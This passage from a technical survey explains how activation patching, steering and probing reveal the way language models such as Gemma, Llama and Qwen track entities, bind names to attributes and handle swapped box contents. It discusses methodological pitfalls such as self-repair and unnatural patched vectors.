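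Prakash and colleagues applied this idea to their stories. In one pair, the recipient's answer was "coffee" and the donor's was "tea". They predicted that a copied pointer would make the model answer "beer", the recipient's other drink. When they patched the vector at the colon between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer" in nearly every case. When they patched it beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea". So between layers 34 and 52 the vector contains information about where to look, and beyond layer 56 it contains the word itself.

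To see how the scoring works, imagine that we run the mixed patch at one layer on 200 pairs that the model answers correctly without a patch:

| Answer after the patch | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| "toy" | 130 |
| "sock" | 44 |
| "drum" | 18 |
| Something else | 8 |

The IIA is 130/200, or 65%, for the address hypothesis and 18/200, or 9%, for the stored value. In 22% of pairs the patch didn't change the answer. With 200 pairs, the 65% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The highest score in the whole grid would be too optimistic an estimate, since with more than a thousand cells some will score high by luck. The chosen cell needs a second test on new pairs.

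Oh and Demberg also tested whether the state transfers for the other boxes. If the full stop holds a complete state that the model reads, the model should answer "sock" for Box S and "rabbit" for Box T after the address patch. If only the answer about Box R changes, the full stop doesn't hold such a state. But success on all three boxes wouldn't settle whether the full stop stores values or addresses, because a complete rule for redirecting labels would produce the same answers.

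Which components appear important also depends on what differs between the texts. Zhang and Nanda demonstrate this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, three *name mover* heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when the second "John" changed between texts, but almost every version of the method found all three when the two names in the opening clause changed instead. Likewise, an experimenter who changes only the objects in the box task could miss the parts of the model that handle the swap.

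### Why the layer of a state matters

Later positions can read a state only in layers above the one where it forms. If the state forms at the full stop in layer 25, a head in layer 15 can't use it. If the colon position has already retrieved its object by layer 25, the state forms too late to be used for this question.

If the model reads a state from the full stop, patching the full stop should have an effect in a band of layers, starting around where the state forms and ending where the last relevant head reads it. If we patch in layer 10, before the state has formed, the layers above can recompute the state from the recipient's text, and the answer stays "sock". If we patch above the last layer at which later positions read the state, the change can't reach the colon.

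Prakash and colleagues saw a similar band at the words for the drinks. They exchanged the vectors at those words between two stories that had the same characters, objects and drinks, but with the sentences in the opposite order. In an 80-layer model, the exchange produced the predicted answer between layers 33 and 38.

A probe wouldn't reveal the upper edge of the band. Li, Guo and Andreas show why with an algorithm that a model could use to follow a sequence of rearrangements. In this algorithm, the state after operation t forms at that operation's token in layer t, and the next token reads it from there. Nothing removes the state from the vector, so a probe would also find it in every higher layer, but patching it there would have no effect.

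The same reasoning applies to a word's original mention. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged some of the numbers in a sequence, then restored the vectors one position at a time in a small ten-layer transformer. At the lowest layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 to 4 the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the position that makes the prediction. Several pretrained language models showed broadly the same pattern. So if patching "sock" in a late layer does nothing, the model may still have used the word, because other positions may have read it in earlier layers.

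For these reasons, patching a single layer gives only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state. A better experiment patches the full stop in every layer and compares the results with the layers where a probe can decode the state.

### When the patch fails but the model does read the state

Duplicate copies are the simplest cause, and patching several positions together controls for them. Li, Guo and Andreas use an extreme version called *prefix patching*, which replaces all the vectors up to a given token at one layer. If this has no effect, nothing the model reads from those positions above that layer changes its answer. If it has an effect, some part of the prefix matters, but the experiment doesn't show which. In the box example, a prefix that runs through the swap sentence also includes the original mention of the sock, so "cup" could come from either place. Patching only the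 tokens of the swap sentence avoids this problem.

Models can have redundant computation as well as redundant storage. When Garg and Beck removed all eight attention heads from one layer of a small model, its accuracy on damaged sequences, averaged over the layers they tried, stayed close to normal. The average could hide one layer that matters a good deal, but the result suggests that the model has several ways to reach the same answer.

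Later layers may also undo the patch. In those layers, the full stop still attends to earlier tokens, which carry the recipient's "sock". If the model computes the state over several layers, this can overwrite the "cup" we copied in. To prevent this, we can replace the full stop's activations with the donor's at every layer in a range.

Zhang and Nanda patched feedforward outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, using windows of three, five and ten layers. The largest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. They suspect that patching a window stops corrupted information from flowing back in, which is the purpose of using a window here, but also that several layers may together do something no single layer does. Patching a window can show that the full stop matters over a range of layers, but not which layer in the range is responsible.

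*Self-repair* is a more awkward problem, because the rest of the model reacts to the change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. Researchers had first noticed this with the sentences about John and Mary, where disabling the name movers did surprisingly little harm. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much of the repair comes from each later head. If a head contributes x to the logit difference before the change and y after it, its share of the repair is y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all the later heads. Two heads account for 39% of the repair. Both normally push down the name that the name movers promote, and they do so less when the name movers are disabled.

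Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as what it adds straight to the logit of the correct next word, leaving out anything it does through later components. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

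Part of this comes from plain arithmetic. Before the output step, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length, in a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output often makes the vector shorter, which scales up everything that remains. With S′ for the new divisor and D for the change in the head's direct effect,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D.

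If the original logit is 15, D is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02 (all invented numbers), the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

Similar reactions could shrink the effect of patching a state. If the full stop supplies "cup" after the patch, heads that suppress the leading candidate may start to push "cup" down. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the LayerNorm scale, using path patching, and not replacing activations with zeros, which changes the vector's length the most. Freezing every later head would remove the effect being tested, because the full stop can only influence the colon through those heads. A more careful check measures what each head contributes to "cup" and "sock"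 before and after the patch, as *Copy Suppression* does for the names.

Self-repair is also usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes overcorrected, but on average a small effect remained. Self-repair is therefore more likely to reduce a patch's effect than to cancel it, which is a good reason to report the logit difference alongside the IIA.

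### When the patch works for another reason

A whole vector contains much more than one entity's state. With the value patch, the donor's full stop might make "cup" a more likely answer to any question, because the word has appeared in the text. The model would then answer "cup" about Box R without reading anything about Box R.

A different donor can rule this out. Suppose the donor text puts the cup in Box T and leaves the sock in Box S, with the same swap of S and R. Box R then holds the sock in both texts, so a model that reads the state should still answer "sock" after the patch. If it answers "cup", the patch has only made that word more likely. Another useful donor has the same objects in the same boxes but different wording around them, provided that the tokens still line up. Patching from this donor should not change the answer, and if it does, something other than the state is responsible.

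Patching at the readout position has the same weakness as probing there, because in the last layers the vector already favours the answer. Copying that vector almost always transfers the donor's answer, whichever account of the swap is correct, so a high score does not help decide between them. Patching is more informative in the layers where the model selects which position to read from.

The patch can also put the model into a condition that no ordinary text produces, as Zhang and Nanda found when they added random noise to words. On normal sentences about John and Mary, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. When another name replaced the second "John", the heads behaved normally and switched to the other name. When noise replaced it, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides the name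 movers then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when real names were used, so an experimenter using noise could have concluded that those heads matter half as much as they do.

A donor run on a real text avoids noise, but some kinds of patch still create unnatural vectors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural vectors for some state lie within a circle of radius r, including two at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which lies outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

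This may not matter, since the model may ignore the direction in which the vector has moved. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. It becomes *pernicious* when it activates a part of the network that ordinary text never activates, and that part produces the expected answer. They construct a small example with two classes of input, A and B. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the difference between the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Applied to the natural B vector (0, 0, 1, 0), this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). One unit in the next layer computes

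max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

which is zero for every natural vector of either class but 0.5 for the patched one. The network now answers A, and this unit is the only reason. The patch has worked, but through a mechanism that the network never uses on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues measured interventions in real models that used average differences, reconstructed vectors and learned directions. Copying a whole vector is safer in one respect, because the model did produce that vector at that position in the donor run. But no text would give the model "cup" at the full stop and "sock" in the description, and the layers above might respond to that conflict in a way they wouldn't respond to ordinary text.

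Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often this happens. They built hidden pathways into four pretrained models that never became active on the test sentences. They could then switch a pathway off to see whether a successful patch had depended on it. On a task with pronouns, a patched vector's distance from the nearest natural vector was a misleading sign of a hidden pathway. When a success through a hidden pathway was compared with a genuine success, this distance correctly identified the hidden pathway in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, while guessing would be right half the time.

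Checking neuron activity after the patch worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later feedforward neuron in ordinary runs with the same answer, then repeated the patched run with every neuron kept within its range. If support for the answer drops, the answer relied on activity outside those ranges. This check identified hidden pathways in 82% to 100% of comparisons, as long as the pathway pushed individual neurons beyond their normal range. The same check on the value patch would record neuron ranges in ordinary runs that answer "cup", keep the neurons within those ranges during the patched run, and test whether the model still answers "cup".

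They then applied the test to unmodified models, on the pronoun task, on subject–verb agreement and on the sentences about John and Mary. Of the successful whole-vector patches, 0.0% relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring about the most basic kind of patching, but when the planted pathways kept every neuron within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the test caught at most 2.6% of them. It also restricts only feedforward neurons at the final position. The effect of a patch at the full stop after a swap has to reach the colon through attention, and the test could miss an unnatural response along that route.

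## What patching shows about updated entities

We need to know how a model pairs a box with its object when nothing changes before we can tell what a swap changes. Patching experiments on static texts show this in fair detail, and the work on swaps builds on them.

### How a model pairs names with attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA-30b short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked it which city one of them lives in. They hypothesize that the model attaches a binding ID to each name and country, here 0 to "Alice" and "France" and 1 to "Bob" and "Thailand". Under this hypothesis, the model answers a question about Bob by selecting the country with the same ID as his name.

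If this is right, the only information in the vectors at "France" that matters for the answer is a country and a label. Feng and Steinhardt replaced those vectors, at every layer, with the vectors for the first country in another text. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position signals that attention uses, so that Alice and Bob in effect swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply pairing each name with the nearest country.

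They then tested whether the label is a vector that the model adds to the word's own representation. For an attribute a with label k, this means

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k).

Subtracting the first country's vectors from the second's and averaging over many texts should leave only b(1) − b(0), because the countries themselves average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's. The accuracies below are the share of answers that fit the original text.

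| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the two countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the two people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between the countries and between the people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After the edit, the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If the edit had merely damaged the vectors, the model would have been guessing, at about 50%. Exchanging the labels on both sides restored the original answers, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

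The labels also carry over between tasks. On the capitals task with three people and three countries, labels estimated from texts about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for labels from that task and 0.31 for random vectors. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering format in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs aren't the only way models pair words.

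Exchanging the labels by hand carries out the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." A model that reads this sentence can't make the same edit, because "rabbit" and "sock" come earlier in the text. It has to act on new copies of the labels, or on the label it looks for when answering the question. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments don't show which it does, since their texts never describe a change.

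### Following a label back to the word

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced the attention heads involved in a static version of the box task, where the texts describe seven boxes in sentences like "The apple is in Box F" and contain no operations. In Llama-7B, the heads that produce the answer attend to the object's own token rather than retrieving the object from the box letter. Other heads supply the position to attend to. When Prakash and colleagues patched in the activations of these position-supplying heads from a donor text whose answer was at a different position in the text, the model tended to name the object at that position in the recipient text.

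A circuit of 72 heads reached an accuracy of 0.66 by itself, the same as the whole model, while random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The same circuit also accounted for most of the performance in versions of the model that had been trained further on arithmetic and were better at the task.

In their later study of beliefs, Prakash and colleagues describe the retrieval as a *lookback*, in which the model matches two copies of the same label. For example, Bob fills the first container with beer, Carla fills the second with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the second container holds.

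1. The model marks Carla as the second character and her container as the second object. These *ordering IDs* are labels that record order of mention.
2. It copies both IDs to the word "coffee", where they form an address. Next to them is a payload, another ID that marks coffee as the second drink.
3. When the question names Carla and the container, the model copies their IDs to the colon, where they form a *pointer*.
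4. The pointer shapes a query and the address shapes a key. Because they match, attention brings the payload "second drink" to the colon.
5. This ID now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word.

The patches at the colon that swapped "coffee" for "beer" and then for "tea" test the last step, and exchanging the vectors at the two drinks tests the second. Prakash and colleagues tested the first step by patching the names of the characters and containers. The address and the pointer both derive from these names, so the patch changes both in the same way. They still match, and the answer should stay the same. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. Feng and Steinhardt's table follows the same logic, since changing one side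 of a match redirects the model unless the other side changes with it.

Each of these experiments used only 80 pairs of stories, but Prakash and colleagues ran them on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Some of their stories also contain something close to an update. A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes what Bob knows, so the right answer about his belief goes from "unknown" to a drink. To find where the model stores this information, they patched from stories in which one character could see the other into stories in which the character couldn't.

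| Tokens patched | Layers in which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both together | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence or only the later tokens doesn't work. Prakash and colleagues think that the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer to it, so patching only one creates a mismatch. Someone who patched only the sentence at layer 27 would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use it. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves the observed character's ordering ID from the sentence, but stories with two characters can't settle this.

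### A swap in Gemma and Llama

Oh and Demberg applied these ideas to the running example to test whether models perform a global state update at the swap or retrieval-conditioned rebinding at the question. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. In three experiments, each averaged over 300 examples, they varied only the box in the question (R), only the box it trades with (S), or only the object that is the answer.

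In Gemma2-9B, information about the object moved directly from its original mention to the colon, without passing through the box letters. Patching the word "sock" at its original mention affected the answer into the later layers, after which the effect appeared at the colon. If the model had stored the new arrangement at the swap, patching the original mention would have stopped affecting the answer at a much earlier layer.

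Information about the boxes took a different route, with patching effects appearing mainly from the swap sentence onwards and moving through the following tokens to the colon. Patching the letters R and S in the description didn't carry an effect forward to the answer. So the model does take something from the swap sentence, and it seems to be about which boxes traded places, not what they contain.

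Oh and Demberg also compared patching the full stop after the swap with patching the colon, using questions about each of the three boxes. Patching the full stop moved the logits towards the donor's answer only for the box in the original question, while patching the colon moved them further and for all three boxes. They conclude that the model has some information about the swap before the question but determines the binding mainly at retrieval.

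The stronger effect at the colon is weak evidence for this, since both accounts predict it in the late layers. The difference between boxes is better evidence, because if the full stop held the complete arrangement, patching there should have transferred it for every box.

But the difference is also hard to explain by rebinding. A complete rule for redirecting labels should work for both boxes that the swap names. The question can't cause the difference, because the activations at the full stop are the same whichever box it names later. Perhaps the full stop mostly holds information about the box letter just before it, and the model reads the rest from the letters themselves. Oh and Demberg patched only the full stop in this test, so the test could also have missed a state spread over several tokens of the swap sentence.

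They repeated both analyses in Gemma2-9B with five boxes and an additional distractor swap, and report consistent results.

### The heads that carry out the redirection

To find the heads responsible, Oh and Demberg used path patching on 100 pairs of texts, with the objects in each donor text assigned to boxes at random. They worked backwards from the output, first ranking heads by how much patching their direct path to the output lowered the probability of the correct object, and in later stages by their effect through the heads already chosen. The five stages produced five groups of heads, from which they removed any head that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. This left 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma2-9B.

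| Group | Role that Oh and Demberg propose | Heads left in Gemma2-9B | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding anchor | Writes the box's label at its mention | 0 | – |
| Swap position transmitter | Passes the label along the swap | 1 | Layer 17 |
| Position updater | Attends to the box that the swap points to | 9 | Layers 16–22 |
| Dereferencer | Uses the updated label to choose where to look | 17 | Layers 21–32 |
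| Answer retriever | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 11 | Layers 21–40 |

No binding anchor remained after the pruning. Oh and Demberg suggest that the labels may already be in the residual stream by then, where pruning the heads would not remove them.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output and ran 300 new examples. The correct object had the highest logit among the candidates in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads, which is about chance with three objects. The correct object's average logit margin fell more sharply, from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit.

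The circuits had accuracies of 0.91 in Gemma3-12B and 0.84 in Llama3.1-8B, and kept nearly four fifths of the margin. Llama3.2-3B scored 0.71 with or without the other heads, so it is the least useful model for explaining how models do the task correctly.

The circuit closely resembles the one for static boxes, partly because Oh and Demberg used the roles from Prakash and colleagues' 2024 circuit to guide their interpretation and followed the same logic in deciding how many heads to keep at each stage. But they chose the heads from scratch for each model, then tested the proposed roles separately.

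That test patches attention weights at the colon. One donor describes Box S first and Box R second, then swaps their contents, so the answer about Box R is the first object in the donor but the second in the recipient. In Gemma2-9B, copying the dereferencers' weights from this donor raised the logit of "rabbit", the recipient's own first object, by 6.79. Copying the answer retrievers' weights had a smaller effect, 2.17.

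As a control, Oh and Demberg used a donor with the same arrangement but with an egg in place of the sock. Copying the dereferencers' weights from this text changed the logit of "egg" by only 0.26. This is a useful check on the procedure, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the recipient text contains no egg, and attention weights can only retrieve information that is already there. The main evidence is the 6.79 result, which shows that moving these heads' attention to another position retrieves the object at that position.

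The dereferencers had the same role in the other models, except Llama3.2-3B. But in those models, the logit of "egg" rose when Oh and Demberg patched the answer retrievers. They interpret this rise as retrieval of content. For the same reason as before, that interpretation is hard to follow if the patch copied only attention weights.

### Do the heads match labels?

An attention head could choose its address by comparing labels, so that a query for label 1 matches the keys of tokens with label 1. Feng and Steinhardt had speculated that some heads do this, partly because the model confuses labels only when they are close together in activation space. Oh and Demberg tested the idea in the dereferencer heads.

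For each label, the researchers averaged the queries at the colon and the keys at the boxes and objects over 100 prompts. The difference between two averages gives a direction from label i to label j. Adding this direction to the query should make the head attend to keys with label j. Swapping the two labels in the keys should also redirect attention. But if the researchers shift the query from i to j and apply the same shift to the keys that originally had label i, the two should match again and attention should return to its original target.

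The main measure is

ΔR = change in log(attention on tokens with label j / attention on tokens with label i).

The table gives ΔR, with the change in the logit difference between the two objects in brackets.

| Model | Random direction | Query shifted | Keys shifted at boxes and objects | Query and original keys shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | −0.28 (0.48) | 2.66 (4.25) | 2.08 (3.51) | −0.12 (1.57) |
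| Gemma3-12B | −0.12 (−0.69) | 0.26 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.04 (−0.49) |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.10 (0.21) | −0.46 (0.15) | 1.32 (1.03) | 1.69 (0.95) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.17 (1.02) | 0.18 (0.83) | 1.20 (2.92) | 0.98 (1.05) |

Gemma2-9B fits the prediction well. A ΔR of 2.66 means that the ratio of attention between the two labels changed by a factor of about 14, and shifting both sides cancelled the effect. But shifting the query changed which label received the most attention in only 47% of cases. Shifting only the boxes' keys moved attention by 1.92 but hardly changed the answer (0.04), while shifting only the objects' keys changed the answer by 4.35. This agrees with the evidence that the model retrieves the answer from the object's token.

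In the Llama models, shifting the query had little effect, shifting the keys had a clear effect, and shifting both didn't cancel the change in attention. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries binding information mainly in its keys. The result for Llama3.2-3B held when they kept only the examples it answered correctly, so its errors don't explain it. Gemma3-12B shows a much weaker version of the same pattern.

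The keys can't be the whole explanation. The model computes the keys of "rabbit" and "sock" before the question names a box, so they are the same whether the question is about Box R or Box S. Something at the colon must therefore differ between the two questions. In Llama, the averaged query direction doesn't seem to capture this difference. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method assumes each label is a fixed direction, and that it may underestimate a mechanism that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. The claim that heads find the address by matching labels therefore rests mostly on results from Gemma2-9B. The broader claim, that the object comes from its original mention, doesn't depend on label matching.

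### When an intermediate entity forms too late

If a model works out the swap when the question arrives, each step has to happen in a higher layer than the step it depends on. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests how this can go wrong. It studied general-knowledge queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", the model must first work out that the performer is John Lennon, a *bridge entity* that the text never names.

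They looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model as the decoder. They copied the vector at "Imagine" into a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the continuation named John Lennon, they counted him as present. The test is generous because one success was enough, and they tried three continuations at every layer of the second prompt.

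In the six LLaMA and Pythia models, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases. It generally appeared in early layers, and the final answer later, at the last token of the query. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When it got both facts right separately but failed on the combined question, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

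Biran and colleagues suspected that in these failures the second step begins so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge it needs. They tested this by *back-patching*, which means copying the vector at one position from a later layer into an earlier layer, at the same position of the same prompt, and running the model from there. This gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. In up to 66% of the failed cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

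That is strong evidence that many of the failures are recoverable, but weaker evidence that they happened because the bridge entity appeared too late. In a model with 32 layers, there are 496 ways to move a vector from a later layer to an earlier one, so picking the best one afterwards will count some lucky successes. The delay also varies between models. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers.

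Later work has supported parts of this account and complicated others:

- *Back Attention* (2025) adds a component that lets lower layers read the states of higher ones, and reports better accuracy on five datasets with four pretrained models. It attributes many failures to conflicting candidates in the last stage of retrieval, though, and not to a late start.
- *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds a clear order in models trained for the task. The last input token holds all the bridge entities, with earlier steps in shallower layers, and the output depends on them.
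- *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a different failure. Patching the result of the first step into the place where the second step expects its input failed completely on combinations unlike those in training. The model had the bridge entity, but in a form that the second step couldn't use.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, find that the order can reverse in longer chains. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was decodable from layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at 5.6. They saw no reversal with two steps, so this doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues' own cases, and early decodability doesn't show that the model uses the answer at that point.

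The identity-bridge result is as relevant to entity state as the delay. Even if an intermediate state is complete and available early enough, it is useless to later layers that require it in a different form.

### How far the query-time account reaches

For a single swap between named boxes, there is good evidence that models fetch the object from its original mention. The patches on the object, the circuit and the attention weights all support this, as do Tang and colleagues' probes, which decoded a box's contents much better after the question than at the operation. But some of the processing happens before the query. Information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence, and the one transmitter head left in Gemma2-9B carries information from it. Wu and Shomali's finding that an operation leaves an address in the cache is consistent with the model storing where to look and fetching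 the object later.

The box task also makes this strategy unusually easy because every object is a single token in its own short sentence, so the model needs only an address to retrieve it. After `a = b + 1`, the new value of `a` may not appear in the text. The model can delay the addition until the question, but it can't simply copy the answer from the text. In the two-hop queries, John Lennon is likewise represented only in the model's activations. These queries don't show that models work out such entities in advance, however, because "the performer of" comes before "Imagine", so the model has already read the request for the performer when it reaches the song's title.

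With one swap, the model may not need a general rule. It can find Box R in the swap sentence, take the other letter, and look up that box in the description. A second swap makes this harder. Suppose the text swaps S and R, then R and T, and asks about Box T. The answer is still the sock, but a model that works back from the question has to follow the swaps in reverse order, from T to R and then from R to S. If it followed them in the order of the text, it would go from T to R, stop there, and answer with the rabbit. A distractor swap doesn't test this, and Oh and Demberg list multiple swaps, other operations and more natural stories as future work.

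Model size could matter too. The swap experiments used models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and Wu, Morris and Levine found that larger models compute more in advance than small ones. A larger model might store the new arrangement at the swap even if a smaller one stores only an address. The belief experiments also found lookbacks in a model with 405 billion parameters, but in those stories each container keeps the drink it first receives, so they don't test updates.

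## Information read for one question and ignored for another

The swap experiments test only one question, which object a box holds, so they can't show whether a model reads the same tokens to answer a different question. Bogdan and Lindsey asked several questions about the same tokens in Qwen3-32B. Their texts describe a series of characters and nothing in them changes, so the experiments test attributes but not updates. They are still the clearest example of a model that uses information for one purpose and ignores it for another.

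### The multi-slot probe

Bogdan and Lindsey used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits, conveyed through behaviour such as dissecting a conversation hours after it ends. The researchers took activations from layer 45 of the model's 64, at four full stops in each character's description, for a total of 32 positions per prompt.

A full stop in Bob's description could carry Bob's trait, the trait of Alice, who came before him, and the traits of earlier characters. A separate probe for each pair of position and character would show which traits are decodable. But it wouldn't show whether the model represents them in the same way throughout the text. The multi-slot probe shares a small number K of linear classifiers, called *slots*, across all positions and characters. Slot k gives each trait y a probability pₖ(y | h), as an ordinary linear probe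 does, and routing weights determine which slot to use for character e at position t. In its simplest form, a probe of this kind predicts

p(y | h(t), e) = Σₖ rₖ(t, e) · pₖ(y | h(t)),

where the weights rₖ(t, e) sum to one over the slots. After training, the routing weights show what each slot reads.

Bogdan and Lindsey's *current-entity* slot encodes the trait of the character the text is describing at that point, and their *prior-entity* slot encodes the trait of the character before. The two slots use largely orthogonal directions, so a probe trained to detect "tall" as the current character's trait will mostly miss it as the previous character's trait.

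The probe's overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four. These figures look low because they include characters from much earlier in the text. They cover 144 pairs of a position and a character mentioned by that point, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed among 15 traits for the others would score about 27%, or about 46% if it also got the previous character right. The measured one-slot and two-slot scores are close to these, which fits the roles that Bogdan and Lindsey give the two slots. The third slot mostly adds the first character in the list, whose trait remains decodable throughout.

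Sharing classifiers could create this pattern artificially, so they also trained an independent probe for each pair. These probes reached 50.3% accuracy overall, and their scores were again high for the current character, lower for the previous character and rapidly declining after that. The second slot produced a similar jump in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from 29.7% to 46.6%.

### Four questions about the same tokens

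To find out what the model does with the prior-entity copy, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists of six characters, with sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They wrote the start of the model's answer so that its next word would be a name, "yes" or "no", and ran 200 trials for each question.

| Question | Edit to the tokens of the later character | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
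| Who came after Alice? | Patch from a text in which someone else comes before | Moves towards the donor's answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Add a conflicting trait for the previous character | More "yes" if added at the feedforward input, none if added to keys and values |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Patch from a text in which the previous character is tall | Almost none |
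| What is the tall character's name? | Patch from a text in which the previous character has another trait | Almost none |

The question about order is which character comes after Alice. The recipient text lists Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, so the answer is "Bob". The donor text swaps Alice and Carol, which makes the answer "David". Bogdan and Lindsey patched only the sentences about Bob and David, in every layer. These sentences are the same in both texts, but in the donor, David's tokens carry the information that the previous character is Alice. The patch raised the logit of "David" relative to "Bob".

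They also patched the keys and values separately, and the keys had the larger effect. This suggests that the copy serves as an address, which the model uses to find the tokens whose previous character is Alice and read the name there.

The question about neighbours needed a different method. If we patched the word "cool" from a text in which Alice is uncool, the patch could also carry over a finished conclusion that Alice and Bob conflict. To avoid this, Bogdan and Lindsey used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations. They averaged the activations at trait words in 1,000 lists, according to the trait of the previous character. With v(x) for the average when that trait is x, they added

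Δ = 0.1 × [ v(uncool) − v(tall) ]

at Bob's word "cool". This adds the information that the previous character is uncool and removes the information that she is tall. The model became more likely to report a conflict when the researchers added Δ at the input to the feedforward blocks, and less likely when they subtracted it. Adding it to the keys and values didn't produce a conflict.

A feedforward block works on one position at a time, so the model seems to compare the two traits at Bob's own tokens. The answer position then needs only the result. The order of the prompt may help, because the instruction to look for opposites comes before the list and the model can apply it while processing the list. In the other three tests, the question comes after the list.

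Subtracting Δ is a useful control because steering can damage a model's processing. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered Alice's own trait instead, steering with either sign raised the probability of "yes", which looks more like damage than a changed trait. Still stronger steering at Bob's tokens seemed to destroy Bob's trait, and the model's output then described the trait as unknown.

When the question was whether anyone is tall, Alice was tall in the donor text and funny in the recipient text. Patching Alice's tokens moved the model towards "yes", while patching Bob's had almost no effect. When the question asked for the tall character's name, Alice and Carol swapped traits between the two texts. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens changed the answer, but patching those of Bob and David, who follow them, didn't. The prior-entity slot nevertheless contains the information needed to answer both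 questions. Bogdan and Lindsey also report that steering the prior-entity directions has no effect when the model recites the whole list.

### Use depends on the question

Whether a model causally uses the information at a token depends on the question it has to answer. We can write the effect of an edit as E(i, ℓ, q), for position i, layer ℓ and question q, whereas a probe's accuracy does not depend on q. For Bob's tokens, E is substantial when q is "Who came after Alice?" and close to zero when q is "Who is tall?" A researcher who asked only the second question might conclude that the model never reads the copy.

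Oh and Demberg found that the full stop has only a limited effect on answers about what a box contains. Answers to other questions, such as "Which box did Box R trade with?" or whether the contents of Box R have changed, might depend much more on the swap sentence. If so, the model would use the update tokens as a record of the swap but not of the boxes' contents.

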